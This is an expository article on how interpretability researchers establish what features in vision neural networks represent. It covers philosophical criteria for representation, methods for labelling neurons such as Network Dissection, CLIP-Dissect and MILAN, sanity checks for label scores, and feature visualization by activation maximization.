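# What learned visual features in neural networks represent, and how feature attribution is validated

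## Vision networks, their features, and what it takes to represent something

A learned visual feature is an internal variable of an artificial neural network whose value depends on the input image. These variables form during training, without anyone programming them, as an algorithm gradually adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of pictures. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, maintain that many of these variables represent something a person would recognise, such as a curve, a dog's snout or a traffic light. Related research produces heatmaps that mark which parts of a picture an output depended on. Both kinds of claim have often gone beyond the evidence, and much research now tests them.

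### Layers, units and directions

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each category on a fixed list; the category with the highest score counts as its answer. Between input and output lie layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers from those of the layer before. A layer consists of units. In the basic design a unit multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero:

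activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The activation of a unit is simply the number it outputs for a given image.

Much of the evidence on visual features comes from convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position of an image. For example, a three-by-three grid might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. It gives 3 on a patch that is black (0) at the left and white (1) at the right, and 0 on a patch of even brightness, so it detects vertical edges that go from dark to light. The outputs of one grid over the whole image form a channel. Researchers usually treat a channel as a single unit and use its largest or average value as its activation for the image. Later layers apply the same operation to the channels of earlier layers, and their units can respond to combinations of edges and, in still later layers, to textures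 and parts of objects.

A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others, so information about a dog's ear can reach the token for a patch of sky.

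Many of the networks in this literature learned from ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. Its standard version has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. More than a hundred of these are dog breeds, which partly explains why dog features turn up so often.

A feature may be a single unit or a direction, which is a fixed weighting of many units in a layer that combines their activations into one number. If two units have activations 3 and 4, and the direction weights them by 0.6 and 0.8, the feature's value is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Researchers looked beyond single units because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the philosophy of interpretability, quotes a 2020 description by Olah and colleagues of a unit that responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry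 legs, and to the shiny fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for separating these features.

### Carrier, content and two senses of attribution

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows with quotations that interpretability papers sometimes use it for something inside the network, such as a curve detector in an early layer, and sometimes for something in the picture, such as the curve. Philosophers of mind distinguish the carrier of a representation, which they call its vehicle, from its content. On a map, the carrier is a printed blue line and the content is a river. Reserving "feature" for the carrier avoids confusion. Whether a classifier represents dogs or merely fluffy things is then a question about content, while whether a unit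 or a direction carries the representation, and in which layer, is a question about the carrier. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the same separation, partly because evidence that answers one question may not answer the other.

"Attribution" also has two senses. In the first sense, a researcher attributes a content to a feature, for example by concluding that a certain unit stands for dog snouts. In the second, known as "feature attribution", the features are usually the input pixels, and the researcher scores each pixel or region for its importance to one output. The scores form an attribution map, and researchers typically compute them using gradients or by removing parts of the image.

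A heat map of one photograph does not show which features a network has learned to represent. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, the philosopher Duede (2023) describes a correctly classified photograph of an eagle whose map is warm over the beak, the eyes and the border between white head and dark body. An observer might conclude that the network has learned "beak", "eyes" and "white head", but the map only marks places in that photograph and identifies no internal variable that responds to beaks in general. It may also omit part of how the network classified this photograph, since the inactivity of some units can matter to the answer as much as the activity of others.

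### Four requirements and an invented unit

Neuroscientists have worked for decades on how to establish what a neuron's response represents. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort their evidence into four relations between a response and a property. A response is sensitive to a property if an observer can infer the property from the response. It is specific to the property if little else makes the response vary. It is invariant to another property if changing that other property doesn't affect the response while the property of interest is held constant. It is functional if later processes use the information it carries. All four are matters of degree, and they can be applied fairly easily to artificial neural networks.

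The first three have formulas. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how much a quantity varies, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(s; r) is the number of bits by which knowledge of s reduces uncertainty about r, or the reverse. With s for the property of interest, n for another property and r for the response:

- sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)
- specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)
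- invariance to n = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), where the bar means "given"

Suppose a small classifier can answer only "dog" or "cat", and a researcher shows it four pictures of dogs and four of cats, half of each on grass and half indoors. One unit has activation 0 for every cat, 2 for the dogs indoors and 4 for the dogs on grass.

Half the pictures show a dog, so H(s) = 1 bit. You can always tell from the activation whether a dog is present, so I(s; r) = 1 and sensitivity is 1/1 = 1. The activation is 0 half the time and 2 or 4 a quarter of the time each, so H(r) = 1.5 bits and specificity is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The half bit of variation that remains once you know whether a dog is present comes entirely from the background, so I(n; r | s) and H(r | s) are both 0.5 and invariance to grass is 0. If the values 2 and 4 had instead depended on the size of the dog in the frame, with small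 and large dogs equally common in both settings, specificity would still have been 0.67 but invariance to grass would have been 1.

To test whether the classifier uses the unit, the researcher has to intervene on it. Suppose the dog score is 1 + 2r, where r is the unit's response, and the cat score is 3 for every picture. With the unit intact, the dog score is 9 or 5 for the dog pictures and 1 for the cat pictures, so all eight answers are right. If the researcher sets the unit to zero (an ablation), the dog score drops to 1 for every dog picture, and the classifier answers "cat" all eight times, getting the four dogs wrong and the four cats still right. If instead the next layer gave this unit a weight of zero and took the same information from a duplicate, the unit's sensitivity, specificity and invariance would be unchanged, but ablating it would not change any answer.

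| Requirement | Value for the invented unit | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | Recordings over labelled images; searches for the smallest image change that a feature registers |
| Specificity | 0.67 | Recordings over the full range of activations; images synthesised to drive the feature |
| Invariance | 0 for grass | Controlled changes to an image; synthetic images that leave a layer's activations the same |
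| Use | 4 of 8 answers change | Ablation and other interventions on the feature |

Tests of attribution maps are a separate kind of evidence because they examine how an output depends on pixels, and they can succeed without anyone saying what an internal feature represents. Experiments with people measure whether an explanation helps them predict what the network will do. Comparisons with animals apply similar tests to neurons and network features.

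Pohl and colleagues do not expect a specificity of 1 in a brain, because noise, arousal and wandering attention also drive neurons. A standard classifier has none of these in ordinary use. The same picture gives the same activation every time, so any shortfall in specificity must come from something else in the picture, which a researcher can in principle find. The formulas also rely on entropy, which counts distinct values regardless of how far apart they are. Activations of 4.0 and 4.1 would have given the invented unit the same invariance of 0 as activations of 2 and 4, though the smaller difference would rarely matter. For continuous quantities such as activations, the result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the scale. The formulas are more useful for stating what a test measures, which is how Pohl and colleagues use them, than as scores to report.

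### Why correlation is too cheap

Many claims about what a unit represents begin with a correlation, such as the unit being active when dogs are present and quiet when they are not. But if all four dogs in a sample stand on grass and all four cats sit indoors, a unit that responds only to grass, with activation 4 on grass and 0 indoors, correlates perfectly with dogs. Its sensitivity and specificity for dogs are both 1. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an apple variety that is red when ripe and green when unripe, where a neural response to colour looks just like a response to ripeness.

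A researcher can fix this by varying the two properties independently, or by computing sensitivity with the background held constant, I(s; r | n) / H(s | n). In the sample with dogs only on grass, this fraction is 0/0 because the background already determines the animal, and more pictures of the same kind would not help. When the researcher adds dogs indoors and cats on grass, the grass unit's sensitivity to dogs falls to 0. The earlier unit's sensitivity stays at 1, because that unit is 0 for cats in either setting. Natural photographs contain many pairings like dogs and grass, and researchers can only control for the ones they think of.

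Even complete information about a property is not enough to represent it. Processing steps can preserve or lose information about the input, but they cannot add to it. Any information about dogs in a late layer is therefore already in the pixels, where a sufficiently complex decoder could extract it, yet nobody concludes that a pixel represents dogs. According to Pohl and colleagues, later stages add specificity to complex properties and invariance to simple ones, in a form that the next stage can use. Correlation can also miss a real dependence. For example, a unit that responds to both very dark and very bright pictures may show no linear correlation with brightness.

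Finally, observation alone cannot establish that a network uses the information a unit carries, because use is causal. A unit may carry information about dogs and even predict the answer "dog" because it shares a cause with that answer. Pohl and colleagues recount the classic demonstration of use in neuroscience, an intervention by Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990). They stimulated neurons in a monkey's visual cortex that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and the animal's reports shifted towards that direction.

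### The fox and the possibility of error

If a unit represents whatever activates it, it can never misrepresent anything. Suppose a photograph of a fox activates the dog unit. We would normally call this a mistake, but on this view the unit represents "dog or fox", so its response is correct. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation must answer it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise holds that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent.

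The usual solution is to define a state's content by its function, meaning what the rest of the system does with it. ImageNet has several categories for foxes. If a unit's activation raises the scores of dog breeds and lowers those of foxes, the network uses it as a sign of dogs, and its activity for the fox is an error. If it raises both, "canine face" is the better description, and the activity was not an error. In the two-answer classifier above, nothing downstream distinguishes dogs from canine animals generally, so the content stays indeterminate between them however many responses to pictures the researcher records.

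*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a more exact version of the same idea. A simple algorithm describes a network well if intervening on the algorithm's variables has effects that match those of intervening on the corresponding parts of the network. Often the match appears only after a change of coordinates, so the corresponding part is a direction rather than a single unit. Suppose a network follows such an algorithm closely but imperfectly, and the algorithm has a variable for "the two shapes are the same". On some inputs, the corresponding part of the network is in the state for "same" although the shapes differ, and the output is wrong. It is reasonable to say that this part misrepresents the shapes, which may help explain the error.

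A state's function might depend on what it does now or on its history. Classical theories define function by evolutionary past, so they have difficulty with "Swampman", an imaginary being identical to an ordinary person but without any past. A neural counterpart would be a set of weights identical to a trained classifier's but generated by chance by a random number generator. Recordings and ablations would give the same results for both networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* favours the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments. This suits experimenters, because their tests examine the network as it is now.

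Allowing for error also means we should demand less sensitivity. As Pohl and colleagues remark, people who are bad at telling trees apart will often mistake something else for a beech. Yet these people may still be representing the species of the tree, though inaccurately.

### The dispute over local representation

All of this assumes that parts of a network represent something. Some philosophers doubt this, though part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity that Boge (2024) points out in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. A network can be a representation, as a scientific model is of its target, or it can have representations, as an animal does.

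Duede finds it trivially true that deep networks represent in the functional sense common in neuroscience, but he denies that their parts map onto parts of the world. In a linear regression, nearly every term has an interpretation. In a lattice gas automaton, which simulates fluid flow on a coarse grid, few of the parts correspond to anything in the fluid, although the whole reproduces its behaviour. Duede considers deep networks closer to the automaton. Their inputs and outputs have clear interpretations, but no one has yet shown that their hidden units do. Duede's revised abstract describes their representational capacity as "largely global" rather than decomposable into "stable, local subrepresentations".

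Duede reaches this conclusion by rebutting the arguments against it. He objects to inferring it from the resemblance between convolutional networks and the visual cortex, because the cortex has roughly ten times as much feedback as forward flow, and because the inference is like explaining how aeroplanes fly by pointing out that birds have wings too. He also argues that successive layers can compose functions without composing meanings, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting rather than the orchard. If networks spread each content over all their units, Duede thinks this counts against individual units having contents of their own. Adding a single training picture or repeating the training changes what every unit contributes, so a unit's content would be an accident of the training run.

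The last of these arguments is too weak, because it shows only that a given unit in one network need not match the same unit in another. Once a network is trained, its weights are fixed, and so is each unit's role, even if that role arose by accident. Experiments can also test the premise that every unit takes part in every content. In their circuits work in *Distill*, Olah and colleagues claim that networks consist of "meaningful, understandable features", and there is evidence that some units fit this description. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) plots the activations of single hidden units and finds some whose activations for one category are clearly separate from those for all others, so the category's presence can be read from that unit alone. This is evidence that the units are sensitive to the category, but not that the network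 uses them to represent it. Boge reports evidence of use from an experiment by Bau and colleagues, who ablated units they had matched with trees in an image-generating network and found that the more units they removed, the fewer trees its pictures contained.

Boge proposes that networks have "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. These are parts that play the causal role of a concept within some range of tasks but not outside it. His evidence includes other units in the same generator, which put greyish-violet smudges into its pictures. He argues that a network that treats smudges the same way as beds has learned correlations between pixel patterns, not meanings. This seems a fair objection to the word "concept", which implies flexible combination with other concepts. It does not count against the more modest claim that a feature is sensitive, specific and used.

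Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that networks may well learn both human and non-human concepts, but that the evidence is against their being stored in individual units. Whether concepts are stored locally then depends largely on what "local" means. Duede contrasts single units with the whole network, and a direction within one layer falls between the two, because it involves many units but yields one number that a researcher can record and alter. The debate about networks as scientific models continues regardless. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that generic networks fail the conditions for scientific representation, in part because the scientists who use them do not do the interpretive work that would establish it. A network that fails these conditions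 could still contain a good edge detector.

Interpretability researchers have also raised doubts about what might be called the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that every variable in a network's computation is a direction and that each direction has a single meaning that can be understood on its own. If so, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. The weaker claim that many directions have simple meanings has considerable support and is all that most experiments need. The strong hypothesis faces several difficulties. It is unclear whether "dog" is one simple meaning or a bundle of breeds. A network that represents three colours and three shapes might use six directions, while a catalogue of every coloured shape would have nine entries and miss that structure. Some knowledge may not be represented by any particular part of the network, just as a chess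 program can move its knights correctly without containing an explicit statement of the rule. Some variables may also have a definite function without representing anything in the input. For example, a variable might count the steps in a calculation, and a researcher who inspected only the pictures that activate it would probably find nothing they had in common.

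## Recording what a feature responds to in natural images

The oldest way to find out what a feature represents is to run a large set of photographs through the network, rank them by the feature's activation and look for what the highest-ranked ones share. These highest-ranked photographs are the feature's exemplars. The method can reveal features that the network wasn't explicitly trained to detect. For example, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier researchers found a unit that detects table lamps in a network trained only to classify places. But someone has to look at every unit's exemplars and describe what they share, which is slow for a layer of 2,000 units. Most later methods automate this step.

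### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues compare two areas of each image: the area where a unit is strongly active, and the area that people have marked as showing some concept. The markings come from Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for each unit has four steps:

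1. Record the unit's activation at every position of every image, and find the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and keep the area above the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels in the whole dataset that lie in both the unit's area and the concept's area, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. This fraction is the intersection over union, or IoU.
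4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, but a unit can score low even when its whole area lies on a concept, if that area is much smaller than the concept's. Suppose that in an invented dataset of one million pixels, a unit's area covers 5,000 pixels and dogs cover 50,000. If 3,000 of the unit's pixels lie on dogs, the IoU is 3,000 / (5,000 + 50,000 − 3,000), or about 0.058, so the unit counts as a dog detector. If all 5,000 lay on dogs, the IoU would still be only 0.1. The unit would just pass with 2,116 pixels on dogs, although more than half of its area would be on something else.

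To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per unit, with the active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. The figures were lower in the first layer, at 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units detect.

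The best-known experiment in the paper tests whether single units are easier to interpret than random mixtures of units, since earlier researchers had reported that they are not. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, replacing each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. In the earlier example of two units with activations 3 and 4, a rotation would replace them with the direction whose value was 5 and a second direction, at right angles to it, whose value is −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can reverse it and give exactly the same answers. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations produced smaller drops.

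This is good evidence against the view that networks spread every piece of content evenly across all the units of a layer. A later paper from the same project, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), likewise concludes that units are much easier to interpret than one would expect of arbitrary directions. But random mixtures of units are a weak baseline, so the result leaves open whether carefully chosen directions, such as those sparse autoencoders find, would match concepts better than units do.

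### Labels in open-ended language

Network Dissection can only label a unit with a concept whose pixels someone has already marked. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes this requirement by using CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images to turn images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. The more similar the two lists, the better the text fits the image.

CLIP-Dissect computes how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a large set, records a unit's activation on the same images, and labels the unit with the word whose fit across the images best matches its activations. The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how this match is measured. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each unit's correct label is the name of its category. With the 1,000 category names as candidates, cosine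 similarity over all images found the right name for 15.9% of units, while their preferred measure found it for 95%. The preferred measure uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most and favours words that fit these images better than they fit the top images of other units.

Units in hidden layers have no correct labels to check descriptions against, so two evaluators judged the descriptions of 500 random units by looking at ten exemplars for each. On average, they rated about 65.5% of the descriptions as good. Some errors came from confusing a property with an object that has it. For example, a unit in an early layer was labeled "zebra" when it probably detects stripes. CLIP-Dissect also failed to identify that another unit responds to white backgrounds.

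MILAN, the method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes phrases instead of choosing words. Hernandez and colleagues collected about 60,000 human descriptions of the exemplars of 20,000 units and trained a captioning model on them. For a new unit, MILAN takes 15 exemplars E, with the active regions marked, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

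log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term is the model's estimate of how likely a person is to describe these regions with d. The second lowers the score of phrases that people use for many different units. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these exemplars and 0.1 in general, while "dog faces" has 0.15 and 0.005. "Dog faces" scores higher, even though "animals" is the more likely caption, because "dog faces" is 30 times as likely as usual and "animals" only twice. MILAN gives the second term a weight of 0.2 because full weight produces clumsy English.

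MILAN can express relations that a single word cannot, such as grass near animals. Its descriptions agreed with human ones more closely than Network Dissection's did on all four networks compared. It also made mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. According to *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for neuron labels, MILAN needs a curated set of human descriptions, which limits it on tasks far from that set.

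### Why the top images mislead

All three methods rely mainly on a unit's strongest activations, as do people who look at exemplars. Suppose a unit fires on 100 images, 90 of which show dogs, and the dataset contains 1,000 images of dogs. The label "dog" then has a precision of 90/100 = 0.9 (the share of images the unit fires on that fit the label) and a recall of 90/1,000 = 0.09 (the share of images fitting the label that the unit fires on). A person who sees the top 15 images will probably see only dogs and write "dog", even though the unit does not fire on 910 of the 1,000 dog images.

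Now suppose the dataset contains 80 pugs and the unit fires on every one. The unit is then a fairly good pug detector but a very poor dog detector, because "pug" has a recall of 1 and an IoU of 80/100 = 0.8, while "dog" has an IoU of 90/1,010, or about 0.09. If you checked only the images that make the unit fire, "pug" would look like the worse label, because its precision is only 0.8. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that people confidently gave some features inaccurate labels after studying exemplars, heatmaps and a synthetic image.

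### A common form for the scores

Researchers have scored labels in many ways, often without justifying their choice. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that nearly all of these scores have the same form. One list gives the unit's activation for each image, another gives the presence of the labelled concept in each image, and the score is some function of the two lists. The concept list can come from a labelled dataset, human raters, another network or the prompts of an image generator. In Network Dissection the entries are pixels, the concept list comes from people and the function is IoU. When raters judge only top images, the function is precision. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this quantity "recall", because they treat the label as predicting the unit and not the unit as detecting the concept.)

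They then propose two sanity checks that any reasonable score should pass. The missing labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the original number of labels by adding random images, which imitates a label that is too broad. If the original label was right, the score should fall in both cases.

The effect is easy to work out for a hypothetical ideal unit that has activation 1 on the 100 images out of 50,000 that fit its label, and 0 on the rest. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it, counting ties as half. F1 combines precision and recall. The first three columns of numbers are calculated for this unit, and the last column gives the verdict of Oikarinen and colleagues.

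| Score | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Fails |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Fails |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 | Fails |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Difference in mean activation | 1 | 0.999 | 0.5 | Fails |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Passes |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Passes |

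Many failures occur because nearly all images neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, and these easy cases outweigh the errors in accuracy and AUC. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same on real units from vision and language models. To pass their test, a score had to drop noticeably for more than 90% of units. When half of the labels were missing, AUC in the form shown here dropped for only 53% of units, while correlation dropped for 99%. Of 18 scores, only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. But correlation fails if half of the test inputs come from the top activations, a common shortcut in automated scores for sparse features.

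These results also affect the human ratings of Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, because those raters saw only exemplars and could not have noticed a label that was too broad. Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, because the checks alter labels at random, whereas real labelling errors often involve two things that appear together in the same photographs.

### Systems that run their own tests

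Recent systems add experiments to the recordings. In MAIA (2024), a language model that accepts images uses tools to examine exemplars, generate and edit pictures, and measure the unit's activation. In principle this helps with the problem of dogs on grass, since the model can request a picture of a dog indoors. Under the prompts in *AnyBottle* (2026), such an agent forms and tests hypotheses for up to 25 rounds and must then give a label, with "OR" between the concepts if the unit responds to several. These agents can be unreliable. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) re-ran MAIA with GPT-4o, about 30 units had no description after the first attempt, and the open models it tried often failed to write code that would run.

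*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A small language model receives a list of concepts and their scores for a unit and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and their mean activation becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the model also proposes a summary of the three highest-scoring concepts, and the concept with the highest score overall becomes the label. In one case the loop moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the final labels were not in the initial vocabulary of ImageNet categories. *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to models of neurons in the macaque visual cortex.

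On generated images, LINE has an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. But Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC fails the sanity checks, and LINE uses the same image generator as the benchmark. They therefore also measured the correlation, over real images, between a unit's activation and a separate network's estimate of how well the label fits. LINE again came first, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, against 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. The separate network's errors lower these figures, but a correlation this weak still leaves most of the unit's behaviour unexplained.

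Another remedy is to compare each exemplar with a similar image that activates the feature only weakly. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that other methods label "spider" because nearly all its exemplars show spiders. Its fifth-strongest exemplar, however, is a web with no spider. The paper's method uses CLIP to find the contrasting images, then subtracts what they have in common with the exemplars. Suppose CLIP represents an exemplar as 0.6 web and 0.8 spider, and the contrasting image as 0 web and 1 spider. The overlap is 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 times the contrasting image leaves 0.6 web and 0 spider. The method labels the feature "spider web", and generated pictures of webs do activate it strongly.

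Over four sets of features, images generated from the contrastive method's labels produced activations about 6% higher than images generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels. On correlation over real images, however, an older method called Linear Explanations (2024) came first, with about 0.28 against 0.26 at best for the contrastive method. Even a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variance. Linear Explanations has an advantage on this score because it fits its labels to the full range of activations, but correlation is also the score that passes the checks. LINE's comparison does not include Linear Explanations. No method is clearly best overall. LINE and the contrastive method are good at finding concepts that strongly activate a unit, while Linear Explanations is better at predicting the unit's activation across ordinary images.

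### What images and words leave out

A method that chooses labels from a fixed vocabulary cannot name a concept missing from it. When Oikarinen and Weng increased CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary from 3,000 to 20,000 words, its labels for the final layer moved closer to the true category names, and they were almost perfect when the vocabulary consisted of those names. LINE can generate new concepts, but it failed to find a feature for graduation attire, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to a starting list of unrelated ImageNet categories.

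A feature can sometimes be identified even when the image set contains no examples of what it responds to. Using photographs without any dogs, CLIP-Dissect named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units and the wrong one for the other 72. It can succeed because pictures of other things may still resemble one breed more than another, but this depends on CLIP having already learned the breeds.

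All of these scores also fail when properties always occur together, like the dogs and grass in the earlier sample. Contrasting images help only where the dataset contains suitable ones, and subtracting them can remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of the exemplars' animal content, and the label became "elephant tree", which is a plant. Bouanani and colleagues recovered "African elephant" by subtracting half as much. On photographs of skin lesions, where CLIP represented exemplars and contrasting images almost identically, full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect. Generated and edited images can separate properties that occur together, but an image editor may fail to remove the object or may leave artefacts that change the activation.

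Moderate activations are the hardest to describe. Oikarinen and Weng found that CLIP-Dissect's labels for the most interpretable units fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things, though colours were an exception. Some of this change is unavoidable because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per category out of 50,000, so even a perfect detector of one breed has no more pictures of it beyond the top 0.1%. How strongly the unit responds to the remaining images matters because the next layer receives those activations too. If a unit has an activation of 10 on 50 pictures of pugs and 2 on 5,000 other pictures, the pugs account for 500 of its total activation of 10,500, and the label "pug" doesn't describe the other 95%.

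## Synthesising the image that drives a feature most

Exemplars cannot separate properties that always occur together in the dataset, as dogs and grass might. Instead of searching the dataset, feature visualization constructs an image that activates the feature as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which popularised the method, argues that this separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. Grass should not appear in the image unless it raises the activation.

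### Climbing the gradient

The method relies on the same mathematics as training, but the weights stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the pixels instead. It starts from random noise and repeats one update, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes as

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where x is the image, a is the activation and η is the size of the step. The gradient ∂a/∂x lists, for every pixel, how quickly the activation rises as that pixel gets brighter. Each step therefore brightens the pixels that raise the activation and darkens those that lower it.

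The earlier edge detector has columns of weights −1, 0 and 1. On a patch with 0.4 in the left column and 0.6 in the right, its activation is 3 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.6. The gradient is the grid of weights, so with a step size of 0.1, each step darkens the left column by 0.1, brightens the right by 0.1 and adds 0.6 to the activation. After four steps the left column is black, the right is white and the activation is 3, the highest possible for pixel values between 0 and 1. The middle column has no effect on the activation, so it keeps whatever noise it started with.

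In later layers, the gradient changes as the image changes, and gradient ascent may stop at a local peak, where no small change to the image increases the unit's activation, even though a very different image would activate it more.

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method as "activation maximization". The networks were small and learned without labels, from either handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) or patches of natural images (12 by 12). More contrast alone can raise an activation, so Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the dataset's average norm, a measure of the overall size of the pixel values. For a unit in the first layer, this gives a pattern proportional to the unit's weights. For each unit in the third layer, they tried nine random starts, expecting several peaks, but most starts led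 to roughly the same pattern. When they fed each unit's pattern back into the network, it mostly activated that unit rather than others. They concluded that the pattern characterises well what the unit does, but later work disputes this.

### Why the image needs a penalty

*Feature Visualization* shows that on large networks trained on photographs, simple gradient ascent produces noise and fine repetitive patterns. These activate the unit strongly, but people can't recognise anything in them. They resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

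Nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but part of the cause seems to be that many layers skip positions. Suppose a grid of weights three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time. Every other pixel falls under two placements of the grid, and the pixels between them fall under one. If the weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at the pixels covered twice, so gradient ascent produces stripes unrelated to what the unit detects.

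Researchers therefore subtract a penalty from the activation and look for the image with the highest value of

a(x) − λR(x)

R measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a noisy pattern activates a unit at 12 and has a total variation of 80, while a smooth picture of a dog's snout activates it at 9 and has a total variation of 20. Without the penalty, the noise scores higher. With λ = 0.1, the noise scores 12 − 8 = 4 and the snout scores 9 − 2 = 7, so the snout scores higher. With λ = 1, both scores are negative, and a blank grey image scores higher than either, at 0. The unit is the same in all three cases, so the picture depends on the researcher's choice of λ as well as on the network.

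No formula captures exactly what makes an image natural, and each substitute affects the result in its own way. Total variation penalties and repeated blurring suppress noise but also sharp edges, so a unit that depends on fine texture may appear not to. Randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step prevents the build-up of patterns that work only when every pixel is exactly in place. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combines several penalties because earlier images were hard to recognise. Researchers have also restricted the search to images that a separate generator, trained on photographs, can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but the generator may add details that the unit does not respond to, such as the lawn around a dog.

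Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place all these methods on a scale from no penalty to real example images. Methods nearer the example end produce images that look more like photographs, but they also bring back the misleading correlations that synthesis was meant to remove.

Their own recipe uses the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad changes of brightness to fine stripes. The algorithm adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, and scales them so that all frequencies have equal energy, which gives fine patterns less of an advantage. It runs for 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%. It is unclear whether adjusting the waves only speeds up the optimisation or also acts as a further penalty. Ordinary optimisation was still improving after very long runs, which suggests that it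 is only slow, but using waves also seems to reduce fine patterns when every other penalty is off.

The target can be any quantity with a gradient. For a whole category, maximising the score works better than maximising the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other categories less likely. The target can also be a direction that combines several units. Adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions produced recognisable images less often than single units did, which agrees with what Bau and colleagues found from recordings. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to directions from a sparse autoencoder, using random transformations and penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

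### Deeper networks

The Fourier method works less well on newer networks, including vision transformers. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) compared the method's images for the 1,000 ImageNet categories with real photographs and found that the synthesised images had far more energy at high spatial frequencies.

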